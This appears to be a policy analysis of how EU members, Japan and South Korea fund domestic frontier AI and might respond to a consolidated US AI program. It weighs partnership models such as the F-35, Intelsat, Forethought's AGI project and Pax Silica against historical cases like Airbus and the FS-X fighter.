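EU governments find it harder to agree on spending than on rules. The Council can pass the Cloud and AI Development Act by a qualified majority, which is 15 of the 27 governments if they represent 65 percent of the population. The EU's seven-year budget needs the approval of all 27, plus the Parliament's consent. The next budget starts in 2028, and most of the EU's gigafactory money depends on it. A single government could therefore delay funding for Europe's compute over an unrelated dispute, such as one about farm subsidies. This helps explain why the Commission's proposals contain many standards but little funding.

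A group of willing governments can avoid the veto by using national money. Eighteen member states have signed the joint procurement agreement for the gigafactories, according to eWeek's *EU Launches €10B Public Funding Push for Seven AI Gigafactories*. But under national funding the richest members pay most of the cost, and they want the sites in their own countries.

The planned number of gigafactories has already risen from four to five and then to seven because so many governments and companies were interested. A consortium may also split one gigafactory among several locations or countries. More sites make it easier for governments to agree, and they suit customers who want to run models nearby. For a frontier training run, one site with 600,000 chips would be more useful than seven smaller ones, since the chips have to exchange data constantly.

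Governments and companies also disagree about what the spending is for. Some want a European supplier, and others mainly want secure access to the best technology, which is usually American. German industry is divided too. The German AI association asked EuroHPC to reject any gigafactory consortium in which a large non-European cloud provider had a dominant position (KI Bundesverband (2026)). Bitkom, which represents the wider German digital industry, supports the Cloud and AI Development Act but wants it to stay open to trusted partners (Bitkom's *Cloud AI Development Act*).

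The European Commission has tried to support European providers while still allowing non-European technology. In April it awarded four providers a €180 million contract for "sovereign cloud" services to EU institutions. The Commission presented the contract as a milestone for European providers in *Commission advances cloud sovereignty through strategic procurement* (2026), but added that non-European technology could meet the minimum standard under strict conditions. The EU has also joined Pax Silica, a US-led partnership on AI supply chains, while trying to reduce its dependence on American suppliers.

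A consolidated US program that shut Europeans out would probably settle this disagreement in favor of a European supplier. Generous access terms would deepen the disagreement, especially if Washington offered them to only some member states. In 1973, ministers resolved a similar split over Ariane by funding each country's favorite project together. Today's ministers could try the same with AI by paying for a frontier developer, regional data centers and American subscriptions in one deal, though that would cost more than choosing one.

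### Airbus and Gaia-X

Supporters of a common effort often cite Airbus. In 1969 France and West Germany agreed to build the A300, a wide-body airliner, after Britain pulled out of the project. The following year they set up Airbus Industrie, which sold the aircraft to airlines, while national manufacturers made the parts. Governments lent much of the development money, to be repaid from sales. Air France committed to six aircraft two years before the first flight.

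The A300 entered service in 1974 and sold badly at first. In 1977 Airbus lent four of the aircraft to the American airline Eastern for six months, and Eastern then ordered 23. A weaker company might have closed before then, but governments kept funding Airbus, and it had a single sales organization that had to find a buyer.

Airbus also depended on American technology, since General Electric supplied the A300's engines. The US government mostly allowed this because an American company profited from every sale, but it was more reluctant to share designs. In 1972 it refused General Electric a license to build a newer engine with the French firm Snecma because the engine's core came from a military program. It relented only the next year, after presidents Nixon and Pompidou had discussed it. Nvidia would similarly profit from selling chips to a European frontier developer, so it would have a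 reason to lobby for export licenses. But a consolidated US program would compete with that developer for the same chips, whereas no American airline competed with Airbus for engines.

The German and French governments presented Gaia-X in 2020 with similar ambitions, as a European answer to the American cloud companies. It became an association in Brussels whose members write standards for sharing data and labels for trustworthy services, and it has never run its own cloud. Amazon, Microsoft and Google joined, and Scaleway, a French cloud provider and founding member, left in 2021 because it thought they had too much influence. The association welcomed the Cloud and AI Development Act in June, according to Daily Squib's *Gaia-X Welcomes the EU Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026). European providers still have 15 percent of the market, as they did in 2022.

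Gaia-X may have made it easier for some companies to exchange data, which was one of its goals. But nobody in it was responsible for selling a European cloud, so nobody was accountable when customers kept buying American ones.

The act's assurance levels resemble Gaia-X's labels, but public buyers would have to follow them. The gigafactories are closer to Airbus. Each consortium would have to raise capital and run its site, and public orders for computing time would help it borrow. But a consortium could fill those orders without anyone in Europe training a frontier model.

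The nearest equivalent to Air France's commitment would be a promise by European governments to buy a model before it existed. The act would make this easier by letting the Commission buy AI systems for national authorities. The Commission expects to handle 2 percent of their cloud and AI purchases at first and 20 percent after ten years. Governments could use that power to guarantee several years of revenue to a European developer that met agreed targets. They would also have to accept that its first models might be worse than the American ones, as the first Airbus customers accepted an unproven manufacturer. Airbus could recover from its bad start because the A300 stayed in production for more than 30 years, but a European model ordered in 2027 would need a successor by 2028, which the governments would also have to pay for.

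## Japan and South Korea

Japan and South Korea are each putting more public money into domestic AI models than Britain or France, but they rely more directly on the United States for their defense. The United States keeps about 55,000 troops in Japan and 28,500 in South Korea, and both countries count on American nuclear weapons to deter North Korea and China. Both also train their models on American chips, so Washington could use either defense or chip supplies to pressure them.

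### Noetra

Japan's main effort is Noetra, a company led by SoftBank, Sony, NEC and Honda. Its engineers are developing a model for physical AI, meaning AI for robots and factory machines. The plan predates the US order on Claude. Çelebi reported in *Japan’s $6 billion bet on domestic foundational AI* (2025) that the government would give a new company roughly 1 trillion yen ($6.3 billion) over five years. The company had been set up by April 2026, and its investors included steelmakers and large banks, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

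On June 30, the day Commerce lifted the license requirement for Claude, Japan's industry ministry selected the SoftBank alliance for up to 1 trillion yen in support (News On Japan, *METI to Provide 1 Trillion Yen to SoftBank Alliance and Others*). Tuoi Tre News' *Japan to provide aid for domestic AI development project* (2026) puts the initial aid at 387.3 billion yen, or about $2.5 billion, more than three times what France announced in June.

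Noetra now has 44 investors, according to NEC's *Noetra Launches Full-Scale R&D for Japan-Developed Multimodal Foundation Model* (2026). It plans to build a cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia Rubin chips, starting in April 2027 and opening in June 2028. Until then its engineers, many of them on loan from the member companies, will train on machines that Japanese providers already run. They plan three stages:

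- A reasoning model with strong Japanese, released in phases from the fiscal year that ends in March 2027.
- A model that handles text, images, video and audio together, by fiscal 2028.
- A model that understands space and physical properties well enough to work in the real world, around fiscal 2030.

The cluster will draw 140 megawatts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and Japan unveil world's first national AI infrastructure*. That is 14 times the power Mistral used to train its best model, but only a seventh of what Mensch wants by 2029. Nvidia plans to sell a faster version of Rubin before the site opens.

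Noetra therefore looks more like a hedge against losing American AI than a frontier rival. The Next Web's *Noetra’s CEO calls his robot AI startup a ‘last chance’ for Japan* reports that the company chose robots over chatbots to build on an industry where Japan is already strong. Japanese manufacturers have data from their own production lines that American developers mostly lack, and they are also natural customers. A carmaker may accept a model that is worse than Claude at mathematics if it can make a robot fit a door correctly. According to CNA's *Japan plans sovereign AI model, 10 million AI robots* (2026), Honda expects to be the first to use the model, in self-driving vehicles, and the government wants 10 million AI-equipped robots at work by 2040.

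The hedge covers only part of what Japan could lose. A robotics model couldn't do the work that Claude or GPT does in a bank, so Noetra's reasoning model would have to be good enough to do it. NVIDIA expects the pretrained weights to be widely available to Japanese developers and companies, which could keep using them if Washington stopped exports. But they would struggle to train a successor, and IDC (2026) describes the project as sovereignty built on dependence.

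### SoftBank, OpenAI and Sakana AI

SoftBank Group's telecom subsidiary, SoftBank Corp., helps lead Noetra, but the group has much more money in American AI than the Japanese government has in Noetra. By early 2026 SoftBank Group had committed more than $60 billion to OpenAI for a stake of a little over 10%. It also has a joint venture with OpenAI that sells OpenAI's technology to Japanese businesses.

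If a US program took over OpenAI, SoftBank would be one of the largest foreign owners affected. It would want compensation or the right to keep selling OpenAI's products in Japan, so it would have strong reason to urge the Japanese government to negotiate quietly. A French government under similar pressure would, by contrast, hear from Mistral, which would gain customers if American models became unavailable.

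Sakana AI, a Tokyo startup founded in 2023 by former Google researchers, is the best-known Japanese developer outside the large companies. Its reputation rests on getting more out of existing models, for instance by merging open-weight models or combining models from several developers to solve a problem. This suits a company with little compute, but an American cutoff would take away some of the models it builds on. Its shareholders include Google, In-Q-Tel (the investment fund of the US intelligence agencies) and, as theCUBE Research notes, Nvidia. Sakana could help Japan adapt open-weight models in an emergency, but it isn't set up to train a competitor to Gemini.

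Unlike Macron, Japanese ministers have not campaigned over access to American models. According to Asia Times, Tokyo decided to fund Noetra out of concern that fast progress in the United States and China could hurt Japanese industry and national security. Noetra's president, Hironobu Tamba, a SoftBank executive, was blunter, saying that dependence on foreign language models could leak company secrets and carried other serious risks. The government argues for Noetra mostly on the basis of factories and a shrinking workforce, which makes the project easy for Washington to tolerate.

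### South Korea's model competition

South Korea set a more ambitious goal. In June 2025 its government launched the Sovereign AI Foundation Model project to build a domestic model that performs at least 95 percent as well as the world's leading models, as Nam reports in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (2026).

Fifteen consortia applied to the project, and in August 2025 the government selected five, led by Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, NC AI and Upstage. The government gives them chips, data and money for recruitment, tests their models about every six months, and moves resources from eliminated consortia to those that remain. *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and Patel, 2026) puts the total public budget at about $350 million.

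In January 2026 the South Korean government cut NC AI, which had finished last, and disqualified Naver for using vision and audio components from Qwen, a Chinese model family. Naver said it could substitute its own components. The rules on foreign components had been unclear when the teams started, but officials wouldn't reinstate Naver.

Motif Technologies, a startup with fewer than 30 people, filled the vacant place in the national AI model project and built the highest-scoring Korean model, which scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index in August, against 37 for Upstage, 35 for SK Telecom and 31 for LG, according to Lee's *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (2026). The government still eliminated Motif, and the ministry said it had done worse on usability. Benchmarks counted for 40 of the 100 points in the evaluation, expert reviews for 35 and user tests for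 25, as Lee reports in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (2026).

Kan and colleagues think this was a mistake. The user tests weren't blind, so testers may have favored famous companies, and the researchers heard that some reviewers feared foreign investors would take Motif's technology abroad. Motif might now have to leave South Korea to find money and chips. Developers were also suspected of tuning their models to the benchmarks, but Artificial Analysis told the ministry it had found no evidence of systematic memorization, according to 안 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침"*.

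Motif 3 ranked tenth in the world at the time and first outside the United States and China. Kan and colleagues estimate that its compute cost only about $15 million, including experiments. Almost any US ally could afford that, so a decent fallback model may cost much less than the sums governments announce.

The gap between the Korean models and the frontier is harder to estimate. Kim (2026) reports that the August scores come from version 4.1.1 of the index. Artificial Analysis has since added a test and replaced another with a harder version, so Motif's 47 can't be compared with the 26 that Mistral Large 4 got later. Parameter counts give a rough idea of the gap. The Korean models have about 300 billion to 750 billion parameters, while those at the frontier have several trillion, according to Kim's *AAII* (2026).

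### A second, larger Korean program

South Korean officials concluded during 2026 that the tournament would not get them to the frontier. They still plan to choose two finalists, probably in February 2027, but a separate frontier program is due to start in March, as Lee reports in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (2026). The government would buy equity in the company or group that runs it. It plans to spend 3.9 trillion won on 10,000 Nvidia Vera Rubin chips and 800 billion won on training data, with matching private investment, according to Nam's *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (2026).

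| | Noetra | Korean tournament | Korean frontier program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public money | Up to $6.3 billion over five years | About $350 million | About $3.5 billion |
| Nvidia chips | 27,500 Rubin, from June 2028 | About 1,000 B200 for each remaining team | 10,000 Vera Rubin |
| Aim | Robots and factories | At first, 95 percent of the leading models' performance | A model close to China's best open ones |

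The aim in the last column comes from Ryu Je-myung, the vice minister in charge. In an interview published in *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진"* (안, 2026), he called it unrealistic to compete on equal terms with American companies. He described the future model as a national security asset and had not decided whether to let foreigners invest in it.

South Korea's funding is firmer than most of what European governments have announced. On December 2 the National Assembly passed a 2027 budget with 4.6 trillion won for chips, data and researchers to build a top-tier model, as 김 reports in *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요"* (2026). An opposition lawmaker put the whole program at 16 trillion won, including 11 trillion from private investors. That total would be about $12 billion, roughly an eighth of Chessen and Martell's figure for one year of a modern Manhattan Project. The private money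 has not yet been secured.

Computer scientist Ko Byung-chul told 김 that the state should also be the first customer for Korean AI and should buy commercial services instead of building its own chatbots. The government is partly doing this. It has set aside 250 billion won for a free chatbot that runs on Korean models and could serve 10 million people a day, according to *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조* (서, 2026). Three consortia, led by Kakao, SK Telecom and KT, will provide it.

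### The case for expecting compliance

A Japanese or South Korean leader who resisted an American AI program would risk more than a British leader would, because American forces might no longer defend the country. As in Britain, Washington would not have to make a threat for officials to worry.

South Korea has yielded to American pressure on something more important than AI, its nuclear weapons program. President Park Chung-hee started the program in secret in the early 1970s and arranged to buy a French plant that could extract plutonium. American officials made clear that the alliance was at stake, and his government canceled the purchase in January 1976. De Gaulle had also faced American opposition, but South Korea was more exposed because it had a hostile army 50 kilometers from its capital.

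The trade deals of 2025 suggest that this dependence still matters. Under threat of tariffs, Japan promised to invest $550 billion in the United States and South Korea promised $350 billion. South Korea accepted the American terms in principle but bargained hard over the details. It won a limit of $20 billion a year on the cash it had to provide, and American approval to build nuclear-powered submarines.

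### The FS-X fighter

In the mid-1980s Japan wanted to replace its F-1 fighter with an aircraft of its own design, the FS-X. Engineers at Mitsubishi Heavy Industries and the Defense Agency thought they could develop everything except the engine, which they would have to import. American officials wanted Japan to buy or adapt an American fighter. The US trade deficit with Japan was more than $50 billion a year, and they saw a Japanese aircraft industry as another future competitor.

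Japan's position weakened in 1987, when it emerged that a Toshiba subsidiary had illegally sold the Soviets machine tools that could make quieter submarine propellers. That October, the Japanese government dropped its independent fighter design and agreed to develop a modified version of the American F-16. Under a memorandum signed in November 1988, Japan would pay for the development, American companies would get around 40 percent of the work, and the United States would have access to the resulting technology.

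Within months, members of Congress complained that the deal gave American aerospace technology to a rival, and the new Bush administration reopened it to seek firmer terms from Tokyo. The administration secured about 40 percent of the production work too, and withheld the source code for the F-16's flight-control computer. Congress then passed even tougher conditions, but President Bush vetoed them, and the Senate fell one vote short of overriding him.

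Japanese engineers wrote the flight-control software themselves. They also designed a larger composite wing and one of the first fighter radars to steer its beam electronically. The aircraft, by then called the F-2, first flew in 1995 and entered service in 2000. It cost far more than an ordinary F-16, and Japan bought fewer than 100 instead of the 130 or more it had planned.

Japan got a usable fighter in the F-2 and kept a design team together, but it paid heavily for both and needed American cooperation to build the aircraft. That experience seems to have influenced its decision in December 2022 to develop the F-2's successor with Britain and Italy. Japan chose them partly because it wanted to be able to modify the new aircraft without asking Washington.

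Japan had limited options from the start because even the all-Japanese design needed an American engine. Noetra is in the same position because it needs Nvidia's chips. The handling of the source code is a useful guide to what partnership in an AI program might involve. Japanese researchers could get real work, perhaps on robotics, while the Americans kept the weights of the general model. Congress might reopen even those terms after a memorandum was signed if it thought they were too generous.

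### The evidence against simple compliance

Both governments acted without waiting for Washington to cut them off. The Korean tournament began a year before the Claude order, and Japan's plan was public six months before it. Even the Korean frontier program may have started before the order. According to 서 (2026), in *배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정"*, the lawmaker who questioned the program's cost dated a first draft of its budget to May 29, two weeks before the order. Ryu said the reason was that the April preview of Claude Mythos had changed the competition.

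If that is right, South Korea is reacting both to how capable American models have become and to the risk of losing access to them, so reliable access would remove only part of its motive. Bae Kyung-hoon, the science minister, wrote in September that the gap between countries with frontier AI and those without it could become far wider. By disqualifying Naver, the government also showed that it will give up a strong domestic team to keep foreign components out of its models.

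But the United States has not yet objected to these programs. Nvidia sells them chips and promotes them because, as Kan and colleagues explain, it needs customers beyond a few large American companies, several of which are designing chips to replace Nvidia's. Both countries have joined Pax Silica, and neither is trying to overtake the American frontier. The FS-X fighter project also looked secure until American officials opposed it. The officials running a consolidated US program might view a state-backed Korean developer very differently from the way Nvidia does, particularly if the developer needed the same chips as their program.

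### What each would probably do

Japan would probably accept a partnership offer quickly. It could bring money, industrial data and robotics experience, and would ask for a defined share of the work and access for its companies. The FS-X fighter project suggests it would settle for less than full access to the technology. It would keep Noetra, and the US would have little reason to object if its own program focused on general models.

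Japan would most likely respond to exclusion from the program by lobbying in private, buying whatever access was on sale, and using Noetra's models and open-weight ones for sensitive work. It would be slow to turn Noetra into a frontier developer. Serious doubt about whether the United States would defend Japan could change that, because it would weaken the main reason for restraint. Commercial pressure could also change it. If General Motors could design cars with the program's models and Toyota could not, Japan's largest companies would start asking for a rival to the program, whatever SoftBank preferred.

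South Korea would also join a partnership, but it would probably keep paying for its own frontier program, at least until it could judge from the first model whether the money was well spent. If excluded, it is more likely than Japan to fund an allied rival, because its parliament has already approved the first large sum and several of its companies have trained large models from scratch. It may also have the electricity and buildings it would need. Kan and colleagues describe private plans for 8.4 gigawatts of data centers by 2029, much of it probably for Anthropic or OpenAI. If American tenants left and the government took over just 5 percent of that capacity, it would have three times the power of Noetra's cluster.

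That prediction depends on access to American chips. South Korean companies design AI chips, but Kan and colleagues judge them well behind Nvidia's, so most of the expansion would stop if Washington refused export licenses. If Washington objected to South Korea's program itself and linked the issue to keeping American troops in the country, the government would probably scale the program back to industrial models, as it gave up a French nuclear reprocessing plant in 1976. A withdrawal of American troops would instead give the government more reason to expand the program.

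South Korea's government doesn't expect to choose who will run its frontier program until about February 2027, and the chips will come after that. If the United States consolidated its developers before then, South Korea would have only the models from its tournament and a budget it had barely begun to spend to bargain with.

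## Offers of partnership in a US-led program

If South Korea joined a US-led program, the terms would partly determine whether it kept paying for its own frontier models. Washington could offer an ally up to four rights: access to the program's models, information about how the program develops them, a vote on how it uses them, and protection against being cut off. Researchers have designed partnerships that combine these rights in different ways, mostly by adapting older programs in which the United States shared a valuable technology. Washington's offers so far include almost none of these rights.

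### Belfield's public-private partnership

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, proposes that the US government, its allies and the leading Western AI companies jointly pay for very large compute clusters and train frontier models on them. The allies would include Britain, EU members, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan.

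The US government would want these countries as partners partly for their money. Belfield expects frontier clusters to cost hundreds of billions of dollars, which several governments could fund more easily than one. The US would need their money less if the program took over clusters that American companies had already paid for.

The argument about resources is stronger. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips, using machines from ASML in the Netherlands, and Japanese and South Korean firms supply other parts of the chain. Britain and Canada have researchers, while Canada, France and Scandinavia have cheap electricity. If Washington kept these countries out, they could withhold these resources or pool them in a project without the United States, though Belfield thinks they would much rather join the US program.

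Belfield also expects allies to make the program safer. They would want to see evidence before agreeing to a risky training run. An American president would also find it harder to prepare a surprise attack with AI if allied officials were inside the project. China might then feel less need to sabotage the program.

In return, Washington would give up a little control and secrecy. Belfield doubts that it would accept voting or a consensus rule. The US government would notify and consult its allies before deciding, and an ally that disliked the decision could object or leave. The clusters would be in the United States, guarded by American security agencies, because each extra partner increases the risk of espionage.

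The plan has five phases:

1. Governments agree on a pilot project and order the next generation of chips in advance.
2. The partnership builds a cluster and trains one frontier model. Members either use it through central servers or receive the weights, which a licensed company or agency runs in each country.
3. If the pilot works, members pay for a larger cluster and a new model, and make that decision again every year or two.
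4. The remaining private and national developers join, because chipmakers sell their best chips to the partnership first, or only to the partnership.
5. The partnership shares evidence about its training runs with adversaries, much as arms control treaties provide for inspections.

The option the partnership picks in the second phase matters a great deal to allies, because only members that held the weights could be sure of keeping the model after a dispute with Washington.

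The fourth phase makes leaving much harder. Mistral or Noetra would have to join or use older chips, so an ally that left later would have no frontier developer to return to. An ally's threat to leave would be most credible during the pilot, but by then the partnership would have made few decisions that gave it reason to leave. Belfield ranks the partnership above both private companies and a purely national project on five criteria, including legitimacy and safety, but last on feasibility.

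### The F-35 fighter

Belfield's main model is the F-35, a fighter that Lockheed Martin builds for the United States and its allies. Eight countries helped pay for its development, in three tiers. Britain, the only country in the top tier, paid about $2 billion. Italy and the Netherlands, in the second, paid roughly $1 billion and $800 million. Canada, Australia, Norway, Denmark and Turkey, in the third, paid between $100 million and $200 million each. A country's tier reflected how much technology it received, which subcontracts its firms could bid for and how early it got its aircraft. Belfield puts the cost of the initial research and development at $400 billion, but that is close to what the United States expected to pay to develop and buy its entire fleet.

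Even as a top-tier partner in the F-35 program, Britain did not get the aircraft's source code. In March 2006 Paul Drayson, the minister for defense procurement, told American senators that Britain would not buy the F-35 unless it could operate and upgrade the aircraft independently. President Bush and Prime Minister Tony Blair agreed that May that Britain would have this "operational sovereignty", and Britain signed up for the next stage in December. Britain still bought the aircraft after an American program official said in 2009 that no partner would receive the source code and that the United States would make the software changes itself and send them out.

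British, Australian and Canadian staff now share a laboratory at an air base in Florida, where they prepare the data files that help the aircraft recognize enemy radars. The work is substantive and sensitive, but they do it on American soil with American tools. An AI program could give allied researchers a similar role.

The United States expelled Turkey from the F-35 program in July 2019 for buying a Russian air defense system, even though Turkish companies were making more than 900 of the jet's parts. Replacing those suppliers cost the Pentagon at least $500 million. Turkey had paid for aircraft that Lockheed Martin had already built, but they were never sent to Turkey. An ally that supplied an AI program with chips or electricity would likewise make its own expulsion more expensive, though not impossible.

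Partners also have little say over how other countries use the F-35. When Britain suspended some arms exports to Israel in September 2024, ministers exempted parts for the jet's shared supply pool. They argued that they couldn't keep British parts from reaching Israel without disrupting every other country's fleet.

In March 2025, after the United States briefly stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine, European politicians asked whether Washington could disable their F-35s remotely. The program office said there was no kill switch, but Washington could still gradually ground the aircraft by withholding spare parts and software updates. Canada ordered a review of its F-35 purchase that month.

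The F-35 kept some allies from building a competitor. Norway, Denmark and the Netherlands have no fighter programs of their own, although they had little prospect of starting one anyway. Britain and Italy, the two partners that paid the most, are now developing their next fighter with Japan. Both had aircraft industries to sustain, so resentment over software can't be the whole explanation. Still, their decision suggests that an ally with technical capacity may take the American product and build a rival to its successor.

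### Intelsat and Forethought's version for AI

Allies had much stronger rights in Intelsat, the US-led satellite consortium. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States could have built a global satellite network alone, but it wanted influence in developing countries and a quick victory over the Soviet Union in space. In 1964 it signed an interim agreement with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia. Members invested capital in proportion to their expected use of the system. They received satellite service, a return on their money and free access to the technical data.

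Votes were also allocated by use, which gave the United States 60.1 percent at the start, and its share was guaranteed to stay at or above 50.5 percent. It could block any decision, but fourteen kinds of important decisions needed 12.5 percent of the votes in addition to its own. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5 percent between them, so at least one European country had to agree. To prevent deadlock over budgets, contracts and launches, the requirement for those decisions fell to 8.5 percent after 60 days. In practice the members made most decisions unanimously.

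The Europeans had first considered threatening to build a rival system, but realized they lacked the technology. They settled for an American promise to renegotiate, correctly expecting to be stronger by then. From 1973 the members capped the American vote at 40 percent, took management of the system away from COMSAT, the American company that had run it, and made it easier to set up regional networks. Competition grew over the following decades, and the members privatized Intelsat in 2001.

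Intelsat kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for more than a decade, which makes it the most successful of these partnerships at preventing rivals. But membership did not assure France and West Germany of a launch, because the United States alone controlled the rockets. Although both countries had votes in Intelsat and access to its technical data, NASA refused to launch their Symphonie satellites for commercial use. They went on to secure their own means of launch by building Ariane.

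Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts this model to AI. Its founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus four countries that are essential to the chip industry: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The shares would be:

| Holder | Share of equity |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The eight other founders together | 15% |
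| All countries that follow the project's rules | 10% |
| Other governments, companies and individuals that buy in | 23% |

Governments' votes would be weighted by their equity, so the United States could settle ordinary questions alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or release its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. With nine founders, six would have to agree, so any four could block a deployment, even though the eight allies would hold an average of less than 2 percent of the equity each.

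Forethought also proposes placing half the compute outside the United States and giving the leaders of every founding country access to kill switches for the data centers. The project would encrypt the weights and divide them among the founders, so that nobody could use them unless six governments agreed. These safeguards would protect allies against an American takeover better than any of the older partnerships did. But the project has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and whoever controls the machines at that moment might be able to copy the weights.

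The kill switches also let an ally stop the program, but they don't guarantee that it can keep using the program's models. If Washington cut Japan off, the Japanese government could threaten to shut everything down, but Japanese hospitals would still have no service. Forethought concedes that the United States might not accept the switches. It suggests a milder alternative in which each founder owns a fraction of the chips and can destroy them.

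Members would have to give up independent frontier training. The draft treaty in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, a newsletter version of the same proposal, would require the project's approval for any model trained with more than 10^27 arithmetic operations. The 3,800 chips that Mistral used for Large 4 would probably need several years to perform that many, so Mistral could keep training models at its present scale but would need permission to try to catch up with the leading developers.

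France is not among the six founders, so it could buy equity and votes but wouldn't have a kill switch. It has the best European developer and a long habit of refusing American terms, yet it would get one of the weakest offers. Forethought keeps the list of founders short because a small group can agree quickly, and its members already share secrets or control something the program needs. That may be sensible for setting up the project, but it leaves out France, a likely rival.

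### What Aschenbrenner and *AI 2027* assume about allies

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the US government would take charge of AGI development by 2027 or 2028. In his scenario, a small group of democracies joins the American effort. Britain contributes DeepMind, Japan and South Korea contribute their part of the chip industry, and other NATO countries contribute factories. A much wider group of countries gets access to the technology for peaceful uses if they give up their own superintelligence projects.

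Aschenbrenner suggests the Quebec Agreement of 1943 as a model for the inner group of allies. The agreement gave Britain a veto over US use of atomic weapons, but Congress still cut off Britain's access to US nuclear information three years later.

*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, gives a much more pessimistic account of Washington's behavior. Its fictional American developer has promised to show models to Britain's AI Security Institute before deployment, but it counts only public releases as deployment, so the British government doesn't learn about the powerful models the company uses internally. When a leak reveals them, allied leaders realize that they have been seeing obsolete systems. They accuse Washington of creating a rogue AI and hold summits to demand a pause. In one of the two endings, the US government takes most of the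 compute from the other American developers and gives it to the leading developer.

Events in 2026 resemble parts of both accounts. Britain's institute reportedly didn't get Mythos 5.1 before its release, which is close to what *AI 2027* describes. But after the June order, most allied leaders asked for access to the American models, not for a pause. In both accounts, allies mostly react to the United States. They accept its offer in Aschenbrenner's account and protest in *AI 2027*. Neither develops the possibility that an ally invests several billion dollars in its own frontier program, as South Korea has begun to do.

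### Pax Silica

The closest thing to an American offer of partnership is Pax Silica, a State Department initiative on the AI supply chain, from minerals to models. It began on December 12, 2025, with seven signatories, according to Verfassungsblog (2026). By the end of June 2026 it had 24 members. Startmag's *All about Pax Silica, the American anti-China alliance for artificial intelligence* lists Britain, Japan, South Korea, Germany, the Netherlands, India and the EU as a whole among them. Taiwan has endorsed the initiative's principles in a separate statement.

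The EU took months to join the US-led Pax Silica alliance. On March 27, member states failed to authorize the Commission to open talks because France would have voted against, according to Agence Europe's *France requests more time to authorise European Commission*. France answered that seven other governments had also asked for clarification and objected to Washington's refusal to negotiate, according to Agence Europe's *France disputes that it is only EU country behind postponement* (2026). By May, France was the only large member state still holding out, according to RANE's *Brussels enters talks to join U.S.-led Pax Silica alliance* (2026).

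French officials called Pax Silica, a US-led chip alliance, an attempt to colonize Europe (Bertuzzi, *The EU is set to join US-led chip alliance 'Pax Silica'*, 2026). Germany, Italy and the Netherlands wanted a united European front toward Washington, and three member states had already signed on their own. The Commission reassured the doubters that the declaration was not legally binding and wouldn't interfere with the EU's own decisions. Ambassadors then approved EU participation without discussion on June 3, the day the Commission published its plan to depend less on foreign technology (Agence Europe, *Member States approve EU participation in US 'Pax silica' initiative*, 2026).

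The *Pax Silica Declaration* has no legal force, which made membership acceptable to France but also means that no member can enforce it. It lists frontier models among the technologies on which the signatories hope to work together. They promise only to "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack" of AI technology. The declaration has no voting rules or limits on export controls.

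The June order on Claude tested that promise. Britain, Japan, South Korea and Australia were already members of Pax Silica, and the Commerce Department cut off their citizens along with everyone else's. The EU signed in late June, while the license requirement was still in force. The European Commission's notice, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026), presents membership as a contribution to European tech sovereignty and doesn't mention the order.

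Pax Silica may still be useful for other things, though none of the efforts described here would restore a British ministry's access to a model that Washington had switched off. Prokerala's *PaxSilica alliance expands to 24 countries* (2026) reports that Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who runs it, called it a "two-way street" and listed several projects, including $50 million for an AI logistics platform in Panama and a manufacturing curriculum with Stanford University. Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) reports that ten countries, including India and the United States, signed a further declaration on protecting supply chains in San Francisco in November.

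Members may have to give up membership in other initiatives, however. In June, 35 countries signed a separate statement that favors pro-growth AI policies over strict regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). Two months later, Reuters obtained a draft State Department letter to those countries, which include Japan, Australia and South Korea. The draft, as quoted by The Jerusalem Post, says Pax Silica membership "cannot be held alongside membership in duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". Reuters couldn't establish when the department would send the letter or whether it might change the text first.

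The target was plainly the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which President Xi Jinping had launched in July. Kazakhstan had joined both that organization and Pax Silica. The Next Web's *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose* points out that the draft never names China. A joint frontier project among allies would not obviously have "expectations" that conflict with Washington's. But American officials who wanted to discourage one could call it duplicative, and the members would have to decide how much they valued Pax Silica.

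### Which right could replace a rival

The table compares the arrangements by the four rights.

| Arrangement | Access | Information | Vote on use | Protection against being cut off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belfield's partnership | Through central servers, or with the weights at home | Notice and consultation | None | Good only for members that hold the weights |
| F-35 | Aircraft in each country's own hands | Some, by tier, but no source code | Over its own aircraft only | Lasts until parts and software run out |
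| Intelsat, 1964–1973 | Satellite service | Free technical data | Weighted, with an American veto | Own ground stations, but American rockets |
| Forethought's AGI project | Models and chips | Through the board | Weighted, with a veto for any four founders | Kill switches and divided weights |
| Pax Silica | A promise to try | Informal | None | None |

Protection against being cut off seems to be the right an ally would most need before it gave up a rival program. In June, allied governments complained that Washington could take Claude away in an evening, not that they had no vote on how Anthropic used it. Intelsat's European members had votes and information, but some still built a rocket because they couldn't count on getting a launch.

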